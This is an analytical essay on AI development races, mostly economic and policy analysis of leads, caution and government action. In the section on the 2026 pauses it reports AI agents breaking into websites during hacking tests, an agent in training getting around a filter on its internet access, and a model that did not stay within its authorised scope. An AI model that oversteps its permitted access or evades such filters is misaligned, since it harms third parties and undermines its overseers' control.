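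The actual effect seems to have been smaller. Claude improved by 16 points between February 2025, when the productivity gain was close to zero, and the release of Opus 4.8. If the gain really reached fourfold over that period, each point added about 9% to productivity (ln(4)/16). Cunningham and his colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. They think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and faster engineers don't speed up research by the same amount when they still have to wait for experiments.

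However, the conclusion is sensitive to the other numbers. The same paper's estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency go as high as tenfold a year, which would double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7% per point. A gain of 9% would exceed that. The effect of each point is probably also growing. If the fourfold gain had come over the latest nine points rather than all 16, it would have met even the 15% threshold. In a note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the calculation very loose and say they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

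Some automation of research would add to whatever lead a developer already had from its chips or staff, long before feedback from better models could sustain progress alone. With an effect of 9% per point, a developer that permanently increased its research effort by 1% would get 1% better algorithms, then a further 0.56% because its models had improved, then another 0.32%, and so on to a total of about 2.3%. If the true productivity gain were only twofold, the total would be 1.4%.

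An acceleration could also stop early. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model and AI can improve only one of them, even making that process free would only halve the cost, and further progress would depend on the other process. Cunningham and his colleagues expect AI to help most where a computer can quickly check the result, as in making programs run faster, and less with new model designs. If the best new methods also bring larger gains at larger scale, as the transformer did, the developer would need more chips to benefit fully from them.

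Training time also limits how fast a lead can grow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that the most explosive growth is possible only if the time each improvement cycle takes shrinks rapidly toward zero. If each new model takes three months to train, a rival two months behind is less than one generation behind.

### What feedback does to a lead

If a developer's speed depended only on how good its own models were, feedback wouldn't lengthen its lead in months. A rival two months behind would reach each level two months later and then speed up just as the leader had. But as progress sped up, a two-month lead would mean a larger gap in effective compute. When effective compute grows tenfold a year, two months of progress multiplies it by about 1.5. If it grew ten-thousandfold a year, two months would multiply it by about 4.6, which could be enough for the leader to do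 things its rival couldn't.

The lead, measured in months, would grow if the leader could also run more automated researchers than its rival. Epoch AI expects automating research to favour developers with more compute, because the automated researchers run on chips. A company could use its chips to do more research without hiring anyone, so a rival that relied on talented staff would lose some of its advantage. Automation would therefore make compute more important, at least for a developer whose models were good enough to do the research, though the other inputs would still matter.

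Outsiders might not be able to tell which company's AI research first begins to reinforce itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that this can happen before progress visibly accelerates. The company would also have a good reason to stay quiet and keep its best model for its own research.

Keeping the newest model private would weaken distillation, because rivals can't train on answers they never see. If followers stay four months behind the best model they can buy access to, and the leader keeps its newest model private for six months, the followers would be ten months behind that model. Rivals would also find imitation harder if they didn't know what the leader had achieved. In the meantime, the leader could use the private model to build the next one.

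A leader that kept its models secret would lose revenue, which it needs to pay for chips, and the usage records that help it improve its models. It could reduce these losses by selling an older model to the public or the newest one only to a few trusted customers. But employees who left would still know the methods, and the weights would be more valuable to steal. Whoever stole them would have the leader's automated researchers as well as its model, and would be limited mainly by how many chips they had to run them on.

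## Whether caution costs a developer the lead

People expect a trusted developer to be careful, which can take time. The developer has to test its models, confine agents that might do damage, and sometimes hold back a model it could sell. If a rival skips this work and finishes first, the developer will have lost the race because of the caution that earned it its reputation.

### How much caution a leader can afford

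*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Bova and colleagues later used this model to study pledges to share profits.

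A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. If the teams know one another's capabilities, the second team cuts its safety to overtake the leader whenever it values winning that way more than accepting defeat. A leader ahead by Δ therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose the imaginary developers Northgate and Southgate each need ten months of extra work for complete safety, and Northgate is two months ahead, so Δ is 0.2. If enmity is 0.5, Northgate chooses a safety level of 0.4, or four months of safety work, and the risk of disaster is 0.6. Southgate could still win by doing just under two months of safety work, but its AI would have only a 20% chance of avoiding disaster. Letting Northgate win is worth just as much to Southgate (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2), so Southgate gains nothing by overtaking. If Northgate did six months of safety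 work instead, Southgate could win with just under four. Winning would be worth about 0.4 to Southgate and losing only 0.3, so it would overtake.

In this model the most capable team always wins, even when teams don't know one another's capabilities. Caution doesn't make the leader lose, because the leader is only as cautious as its lead allows. But a developer that insisted on complete safety whatever its rivals did, for example because its reputation depended on never cutting corners, would lose whenever its lead was smaller than its rival's enmity.

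A good reputation among rivals could let the leader be more careful without losing. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same enmity, but only the second team's enmity toward the leader limits how careful the leader can be. If Southgate trusted Northgate more and its enmity fell to 0.25, Northgate could raise its safety level to 0.8 and still win.

The average risk also depends on how many teams compete and what they know. The table applies the paper's formulas to teams with an enmity of 0.5, whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5.

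| What teams know | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own capability | 78% | 86% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

More teams mean more risk here, partly because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. Knowing rivals' capabilities also adds risk, since a leader that sees a rival right behind it has to give up nearly all its precautions to stay ahead. However, a later paper, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), cites a finding that revealing capabilities publicly usually reduces risk, except in a highly competitive race where a team that cuts corners is almost sure to win.

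### When safety work pays for itself

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every precaution slows a developer down. Jensen and colleagues call what a developer loses by making a system safe a "safety tax", and point out that it can be small or even negative when customers buy only safe products. Few people would buy a fast but unreliable self-driving car, and an AI agent that deletes the wrong files is both unsafe and hard to sell.

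The race model can include safety work that also improves the product. If half of all safety work improved the product enough to offset the capability lost by doing it, safety would reduce capability half as much, and the leader could do twice as much safety work. Northgate's safety level would rise from 0.4 to 0.8 with the same two-month lead. If all safety work offset its own capability loss, even a follower would have no reason to skip it.

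In the model of Jensen and colleagues, being slower makes a developer less likely to win but doesn't guarantee that it loses. Each developer divides its compute between performance and safety, and its chance of winning equals its share of total performance. In their main example, performance rises with the square root of compute. If two developers are equal and one moves a fifth of its performance compute to safety, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 47%, and if it moves half, to 41%. A developer with four times its rival's compute could spend half on safety and still have a 59% chance against a rival that spent nothing on it. A large advantage in compute therefore makes it much easier to be cautious and still win, although Jensen and colleagues find that a modest advantage can reduce overall safety by making the race closer.

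Skipping precautions can also slow a developer down. Suppose a check takes one week and the incident it would prevent takes six weeks to fix. Skipping the check saves time on average only if the chance of the incident is below one in six. This risk restrains a developer only if the developer itself would suffer the harm. A six-week shutdown would hurt the developer that caused it, but a catastrophe would mostly hurt other people. *The Suicide Region* (2025) argues that the race to AGI can stop only if developers bear the losses from ruin themselves, and it calculates how much liability would make waiting worthwhile.

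### What rivals do when one developer slows down

Three models from 2026 describe in more detail how competitors respond to caution. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume that each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts resources toward speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Above a certain number of companies, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

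According to the same article, a company that convincingly commits to caution should make its competitors slow down too. If so, the company would lose less of its lead by being cautious than it fears. Gan (2026) is much less optimistic in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

Gan models three developers over the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research. A catastrophe at any of them would ruin all three, so each takes account of only a third of the danger it creates. They also compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of winning it against any one rival by 2.5. When all three race, each uses half of its compute for capability research, and the period lasts 18 months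 with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the same share for all three, a share of 0.06% would maximize their joint value, and the period would last 69 months with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

If only one developer slows down, it loses a lot and prevents much less harm. The table shows Gan's results for the rivals' response and the risk. The months behind and the chance of winning the prize follow from his equations.

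| Cautious developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Months behind rivals | Chance of winning the prize | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 0 | 33% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 10 | 19% | 68% |
| 5% | 44% | 14 | 14% | 65% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 49 | 1% | 57% |

A little restraint delays a developer less than one might expect, because its compute keeps growing in the meantime. If all three developers halved their research share to 25%, they would finish in 22 months rather than 18. A developer that halved its share alone would finish about four months behind the others, which is longer than many leads in this field.

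Gan describes the numbers as an illustration rather than an estimate. The 18 months and the 75% risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He set the strength of commercial competition so that developers would choose that speed, which means he assumed the speed of the race. The model also leaves out income from customers. A cautious developer could use its spare compute to serve more customers and buy more chips with the proceeds, so the last row probably exaggerates what it would lose.

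Gan disagrees with Bueno de Mesquita's team about whether one developer's caution makes its rivals more cautious. In Gan's model, a small slowdown by one of three equal developers makes its rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer would be worth without it. With a smaller prize, the rivals speed up. Nobody knows the size of the prize, so a developer can't count on others to follow its example.

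Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the companies' top speed. When the more capable company gets ahead of safety knowledge, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. A company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

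The paper's main result depends on how dangerous racing is, measured as a rate of disaster. Let α be the growth in a company's profits for each unit of its own capability, β the loss for each unit of its rival's, and g the speed at which safety knowledge grows, as a share of the companies' top speed. In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5. If both companies race instead of keeping pace with safety knowledge, each company's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5. When the danger is below 0.5, both are better off racing, and restraint can't last. A company that slows down alone gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α, or 1. When the danger is above 1, a company is better off slowing down even if its rival keeps racing, so they can't both keep racing. Between 0.5 and 1, each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

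In this model, a cautious leader loses its lead. When the companies cooperate, a leader that is not too far beyond safety knowledge waits for the other company to catch up, and then they advance together. The leader accepts this because it expects to earn more from a safe market with an equal rival than from a dangerous race. If the rival keeps racing instead, the leader has given up its position for a brief period of safety. In one example with a danger of 0.9, slowing down and then resuming the race lowers the leader's expected profits by about 1.5% compared with racing throughout.

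Secrecy makes this kind of cooperation harder. A company that hides its newest models can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of danger, restraint lasts only if the delay between building and deploying a model is short enough. Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months suggests the delay could be long. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies companies that want to stop only if their rivals stop too. When they can't observe one another well, each keeps going, hoping the other will stop first.

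### The pauses of 2026

Both leading American developers interrupted some of their training in 2026 after incidents involving their own models. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

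Carelessness led to this delay, since OpenAI would have had much less reason to pause if it had confined the agents properly. But it could have continued training after the incident, so the length of the pause was also a cautious choice. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it rises by about 9% in two weeks, which is roughly the most that OpenAI could have lost from the two-week pause. OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after the large run resumed, so any delay from holding back that run probably affected later models.

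OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training when confident in its additional safeguards.

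This pause could have set OpenAI back more per week than the first. Automated researchers need tools to write and run code, so a ban on tool use also stops the newest models from helping to build their successors. OpenAI could presumably still use older models for that work. A containment failure was again the immediate cause, but this time OpenAI stopped much more than the run in which it happened.

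OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is different because no outside incident forced it. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorized to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* of September 2026. OpenAI missed that release date because of its caution. But customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions either, so fixing the fault would have been partly ordinary product work.

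OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra before the end of 2026, so it must have resumed enough work to finish another model. The release doesn't show when tool use and training restarted or how much research time the company lost. Customers faced a fairly short delay, because the new model arrived within a few months of the planned October release.

Anthropic had similar problems. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured security tests dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. As before, the pause followed errors in setting up the tests. Anthropic still released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and that model led Artificial Analysis's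 index when Astra came out two days later. Anthropic had probably finished most of the work on it before the pause, so any setback would have shown up in later models.

The two companies' pauses partly offset each other, because the lead of one over the other changes only by the difference between their delays. If OpenAI lost two weeks and Anthropic lost three, OpenAI gained one week on Anthropic, and a company that lost no time gained on both. Google may have benefited in this way. Its Gemini 4 Carbon was ahead of Anthropic's models on one widely used index until Claude Fable 5.2 passed it in November. But the lead often changes when a company releases a new model, so this is weak evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic lost its position because of the pauses.

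### Promises to pause and calls to slow down

Anthropic had already decided that caution could slow its development too much. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable, used to include a promise to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. A new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

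The new rule resembles the result of Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader can take more precautions when its lead is larger. Several companies are within months of one another, so significant leads are rare and Anthropic may rarely have to stop under the rule. The company paused some training environments six months later, so the change didn't rule out smaller delays. But the change shows that a developer known for caution expected to lose its position if it paused completely.

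On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower development so that safety work could catch up. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the evaluators. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Fudenberg and Koh report that Demis Hassabis also supported the idea and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the American government to back an international effort.

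Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied on 15 September that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. The delay shows that a company can hold back a model without an industry-wide agreement. But Meta was not in the lead, so it had less to lose by waiting than OpenAI or Anthropic.

Company leaders may want common limits for competitive reasons more than benevolent ones. UChicago News quotes Bueno de Mesquita as saying that shared rules reduce the pressure on each company to sacrifice safety in order to keep up. Critics suspect that the leaders want to protect established companies from competition. Both explanations fit what Anthropic did. It committed to evaluators, which might delay it only slightly, but launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. Slowing down alone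 would have meant losing ground to companies that had so far only said they agreed with him.

The evaluators could still make a later slowdown easier. If outsiders can see a company's unreleased models and report what they find, rivals have less reason to fear a hidden lead. But companies can still race under audits alone, which is Gan's objection to the voluntary safety accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September. In his model, raising the share of compute that every developer devotes to safety from 5% to 25% cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The risk would fall further if developers didn't respond by racing faster.

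The timing of a slowdown may matter as much as its length. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three of the 18 months. A leader three months ahead could take six months over that final stretch and still finish level with a rival that never slowed down. Three months is about the lead OpenAI's compute would have given it over Anthropic at the end of 2025. To use its lead this way, a developer would have to recognize that it had reached the dangerous stretch and know that no rival secretly had a better model.

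## Whether public trust and government consent can decide the outcome

Governments can slow a developer down against its will. They control chip exports, building permits and access to their markets, and they can cancel contracts, require licences or take a company over. Some people therefore expect that the developer with government permission to continue will reach AGI first, even if its rivals have more chips or talent.

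A government decision changes the order only if it affects developers unequally. If every developer had lost a third of its chips to a government rule at the end of 2025, OpenAI's compute would still have put it about three months ahead of Anthropic. If only OpenAI had lost a third, the two companies would have been roughly level.

### Chip exports

The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips, and of the machines that make them, to China. This holds back Chinese developers but has almost no effect on the order among OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Export controls therefore affect which country reaches AGI first more than which company does.

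Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute has fallen over time, to just over 5% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that each of the five largest American cloud and internet companies owns more compute than all Chinese companies combined. US export controls are probably not the only reason, since American companies have also spent far more. When Washington tightened the rules on Nvidia's H20 chip, official exports paused and Huawei became China's largest source of AI compute, at least by rated speed. By April 2026, Nvidia was preparing to sell China the more advanced H200.

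Chinese developers also get around the controls. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s into China in 2024. Even if all were H100s, they would add only about a tenth to the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies own. Renting chips may matter more. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. The controls don't prevent this because they cover chip sales but not remote access.

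The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, American policymakers have closed these loopholes and stopped Chinese developers from distilling American models. The United States is 12–24 months ahead, and China can't match the newest American models until 2029 or 2030. In the second, policymakers have done neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic says American models are at least several months ahead today, so its second scenario is close to the present situation.

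The lead-time formula gives a rough check on Anthropic's range of 12–24 months. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI industry. If compute quadruples each year and nothing else changes, the lead is ln(11)/ln(4) years, or 21 months. If both countries also benefit from better shared methods, so that effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the lead is just under 12 months. If distillation also lets each Chinese chip do the work of four, the lead falls to about five months. Anthropic's range therefore depends on stopping distillation as well as controlling chips, and its upper half requires American methods to spread more slowly than they have so far.

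Anthropic has an interest in stricter controls. It competes with Chinese developers and doesn't sell Claude in China, so the controls would hurt its rivals at little cost to itself. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of treating its beliefs about China as doctrine and ignoring contrary evidence. Anthropic does answer the common objection that scarce compute will make Chinese developers more inventive, arguing, as Epoch AI does, that finding better methods also takes compute.

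### Electricity, permits and markets

Permits for data centres are more likely to change the ranking of American developers, because companies build in different places. Residents near a planned site often object to its noise and its water and electricity use, and a local government can respond by refusing a permit. A state can delay many sites at once, as Texas did when it paused grid approvals in 2026.

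Suppose two developers each plan to go from one unit of compute to four within a year, and one of them has a third of its new capacity in a state that stops connecting data centres. It would finish the year with three units instead of four, leaving it ln(4/3)/ln(4) years, or about two and a half months, behind its rival. The halt would not delay a developer that had already connected its data centres.

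A developer whose data centre is delayed could rent chips from another company, as Anthropic did from SpaceX. But if many projects are late, developers have to compete for the data centres already running, and rents rise. That favours Google, which owns its chips, over OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent theirs. Widespread local opposition could therefore help Google a great deal, even if nobody intended it to.

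Losing a market would slow a developer less directly. Since August 2026, the European Union has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to its market. A developer shut out of Europe could still train its next model, but it would have less revenue to pay for chips and fewer users to learn from. If it earned a fifth of its revenue there and had to cut its compute by the same share, it would fall about two months behind. The actual delay would probably be shorter at first, because investors pay for much of the compute. Anthropic reached the top of the rankings without selling Claude in China.

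### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute over military use of Claude is the best evidence so far of what happens when a developer known for caution refuses a government's terms. The facts of the dispute come mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see how the military used Claude.

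On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave them three days to agree to supply it without the restrictions. If they refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to get Claude on those terms. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

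Hegseth's announcement could have put Anthropic out of the race. Amazon and Google, which supplied its chips, work for the military, as does SpaceX, which became a supplier later. If these companies had followed the announcement literally, Anthropic would have lost nearly all its compute, and neither its researchers nor its reputation could have made up for that. Amazon and Google kept supplying it, and SpaceX signed its rental agreement with Anthropic in May.

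On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and that the statute Hegseth used gave him no power to ban contractors from all dealings with the company. His department's behaviour also suggested that it didn't really fear sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a risk, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Dario Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

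Anthropic lost a second case on 25 September, when an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a separate designation under a 2018 procurement law. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", but the 2018 law covers manipulation of a product by "any person". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that they made no difference. It found that the law applied because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that any company replacing Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the government's terms and becoming an official security threat.

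The second ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but Judge Lin's injunction still blocks the wider ban (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

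### What Anthropic gained and lost

A survey about trust in AI companies in general is weak evidence of which company will be first, because distrust of the whole industry gives no company an advantage. People's behavior in the days after the ban is better evidence, because they had a reason to choose between two companies. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, and on 28 February the number of Americans uninstalling ChatGPT rose 295% from the day before, according to Sensor Tower (2026). Over the next few days, uninstalls were about three times the usual rate.

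Some people can tell AI companies apart when a dispute makes the news. Claude rose from around 42nd among free iPhone apps in early February to first by the end of the month. Fortune (2026) reported on 2 March that Claude's active free users had grown by over 60% since the start of the year and that daily sign-ups had quadrupled.

But the ban wasn't the only cause. Anthropic had also updated its products and attacked OpenAI in a Super Bowl advertisement, according to KQ2. Claude was still far less popular than ChatGPT, KQ2 adds, and 9to5Mac reports that its time at the top was brief. A tripling of uninstalls is also weak evidence of how many people left, because the usual number may be a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. Free users bring in no subscription revenue, and they use chips, which Anthropic was soon short of.

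It's also unclear how different the two companies' limits were. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei had called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He wasn't a neutral judge, but outsiders can't check how well either company's limits work. Many users may have reacted to which company stood up to the government rather than to contract details.

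John Jumper joined Anthropic in June, so the label didn't deter every recruit who had other options. Zeki's hiring figures for the company are from 2025, before the dispute, so they can't show whether the dispute helped its hiring.

The $200 million contract was itself a small loss, because Anthropic now spends that much on compute in less than two days. The company says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in missed business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), a Romanian report based on Al Jazeera and Reuters. Anthropic made that claim in a lawsuit in which it has to show harm, and in April the appeals court had called the financial risk "relatively contained", MeriTalk reported. If the company had spent another $2 billion a year on compute, about 5% more than it does, it would be less than two weeks further ahead, given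 that compute is quadrupling every year.

Investors weren't deterred either. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, enough to pay for about two years of compute at its current rate. The next day, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk.

### Whether states back the fastest developer

Opponents of the benevolence argument expect governments to support whichever developer gives them the most power, and to care little about its intentions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argues that a military that depends on an AI system can't plan properly if the supplier reserves control over lawful uses of it. By this reasoning, promising to refuse some orders for the general good makes a developer a worse supplier.

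The Pentagon's actions partly fit this view. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and by September his department expected to move all its classified AI work off Claude within weeks, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. But the department thought highly of Claude, so capability alone gave it no reason to switch, and it also wanted a supplier that accepted its terms.

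Other parts of the government did return to Anthropic because of what its models could do. In April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Seven weeks after the President had told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, officials were looking for ways to use the new model. The National Security Agency and NASA began using it, according to news reports that Judge Lin cites, and White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael treated Mythos as a separate matter of national security.

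Anthropic's reputation brought it users, but a better model did more to win back officials. A government that shuts out the leading developer weakens itself against other countries, which protects a developer near the front but gives much less protection to a principled company whose models are no better than its rivals'. Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, asked the court to reconsider, arguing that companies will stop adopting safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to exclusion (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

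### Rules for everyone, and licences for some

The White House Accord of September 2026 is too weak and too even-handed to change which developer reaches AGI first. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed it, including the company that the Pentagon calls a risk. It places the same modest duties on all the leading American developers and none on Chinese developers, and no court can enforce it. On 3 December the signatories agreed to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that January date.

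Compulsory licences could have a much larger effect. If developers needed approval before training or releasing a model above some level of capability, the leader would reach that level first and have to wait while the others caught up. A two-month wait would cancel a two-month lead unless the followers then had to wait as long. If officials judged each case separately, they could also approve a trusted developer in one month and take six over its rival. Reputation would matter most under such a system, but it would be the developer's reputation with the officials in charge.

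So far the United States has only voluntary federal testing, under a June 2026 executive order. OpenAI supports federal tests of advanced models. But governments can already act against individual companies in other ways, as the June directive against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices.

A state could also take over AI development, and Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act was a small step in that direction. The five American developers together used 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, three and a half times as many as OpenAI alone. A government project that pooled this compute would have been almost eleven months ahead of OpenAI. If China had pooled every AI chip its companies owned, it would have had about as much compute as Meta's laboratory, roughly five months behind OpenAI.

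These figures assume that the chips would be as useful in one project as in several, and that the staff would stay. Researchers who chose an employer for its mission might leave if the military took charge. Even so, a takeover would make a government the first developer of AGI, which none of the companies wants.

### Agreements between countries

A government that slows only its own developers may hand the lead to another country. This is a common objection to regulation, and in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan examines when an agreement between the United States and China could get round it. In his model the follower makes progress in two ways:

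follower's monthly progress = its own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term, spillover, closes about a tenth of the gap each month, since δ is about 0.11. In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from spillover. Because spillover shrinks as the gap closes, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops.

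If both countries agree to pause, each is tempted to continue in secret, so each has to monitor the other closely enough to discover cheating in time to respond. The time to respond shrinks during the pause, because both keep adding chips and a cheater could use all of them. After 24 months the follower would need less than six months to catch up. The agreement needs more monitoring as the time to respond shrinks, until one of the countries no longer finds the agreement worth the monitoring.

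| Terms of the agreement | How long both countries gain by keeping it |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 months |
| Both also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

These figures are illustrative, like those in Gan's model of competing companies, and they depend on his assumptions about how much each country values the outcome. But the model shows why a long pause would be difficult. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the two countries pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040. That 60-month pause would be nearly twice as long as the longest period in the table.

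In the model, export controls also affect such agreements. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and preventing it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Keeping China short of chips would therefore make a pause easier to maintain, but it could also make China less willing to agree to one, since China would be promising to stay in second place.

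## How the developers' record since 2023 bears on each view

The four views would have led people to bet on different companies in 2023. Someone who thought compute was the deciding factor would have backed the developers with the most chips and expected a newcomer with enough money to catch up. Someone who thought it was data would have chosen Google and Meta, and ranked Anthropic last among the large American developers. If talent is the deciding factor, companies should rise or fall as they gain or lose researchers, perhaps after a delay, and a small team of excellent people should sometimes beat a much richer company. If it is a reputation for benevolence, Anthropic should have gained on its rivals, and Safe Superintelligence should have had little trouble keeping its people.

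All of these predictions are about who builds the best models, which is only a partial guide to who will reach AGI first. If AGI requires a discovery that nobody has made yet, how developers ranked over the past three years may not matter much.

### Who has held the record

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and by mid-2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times. The median leading model held first place for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder.

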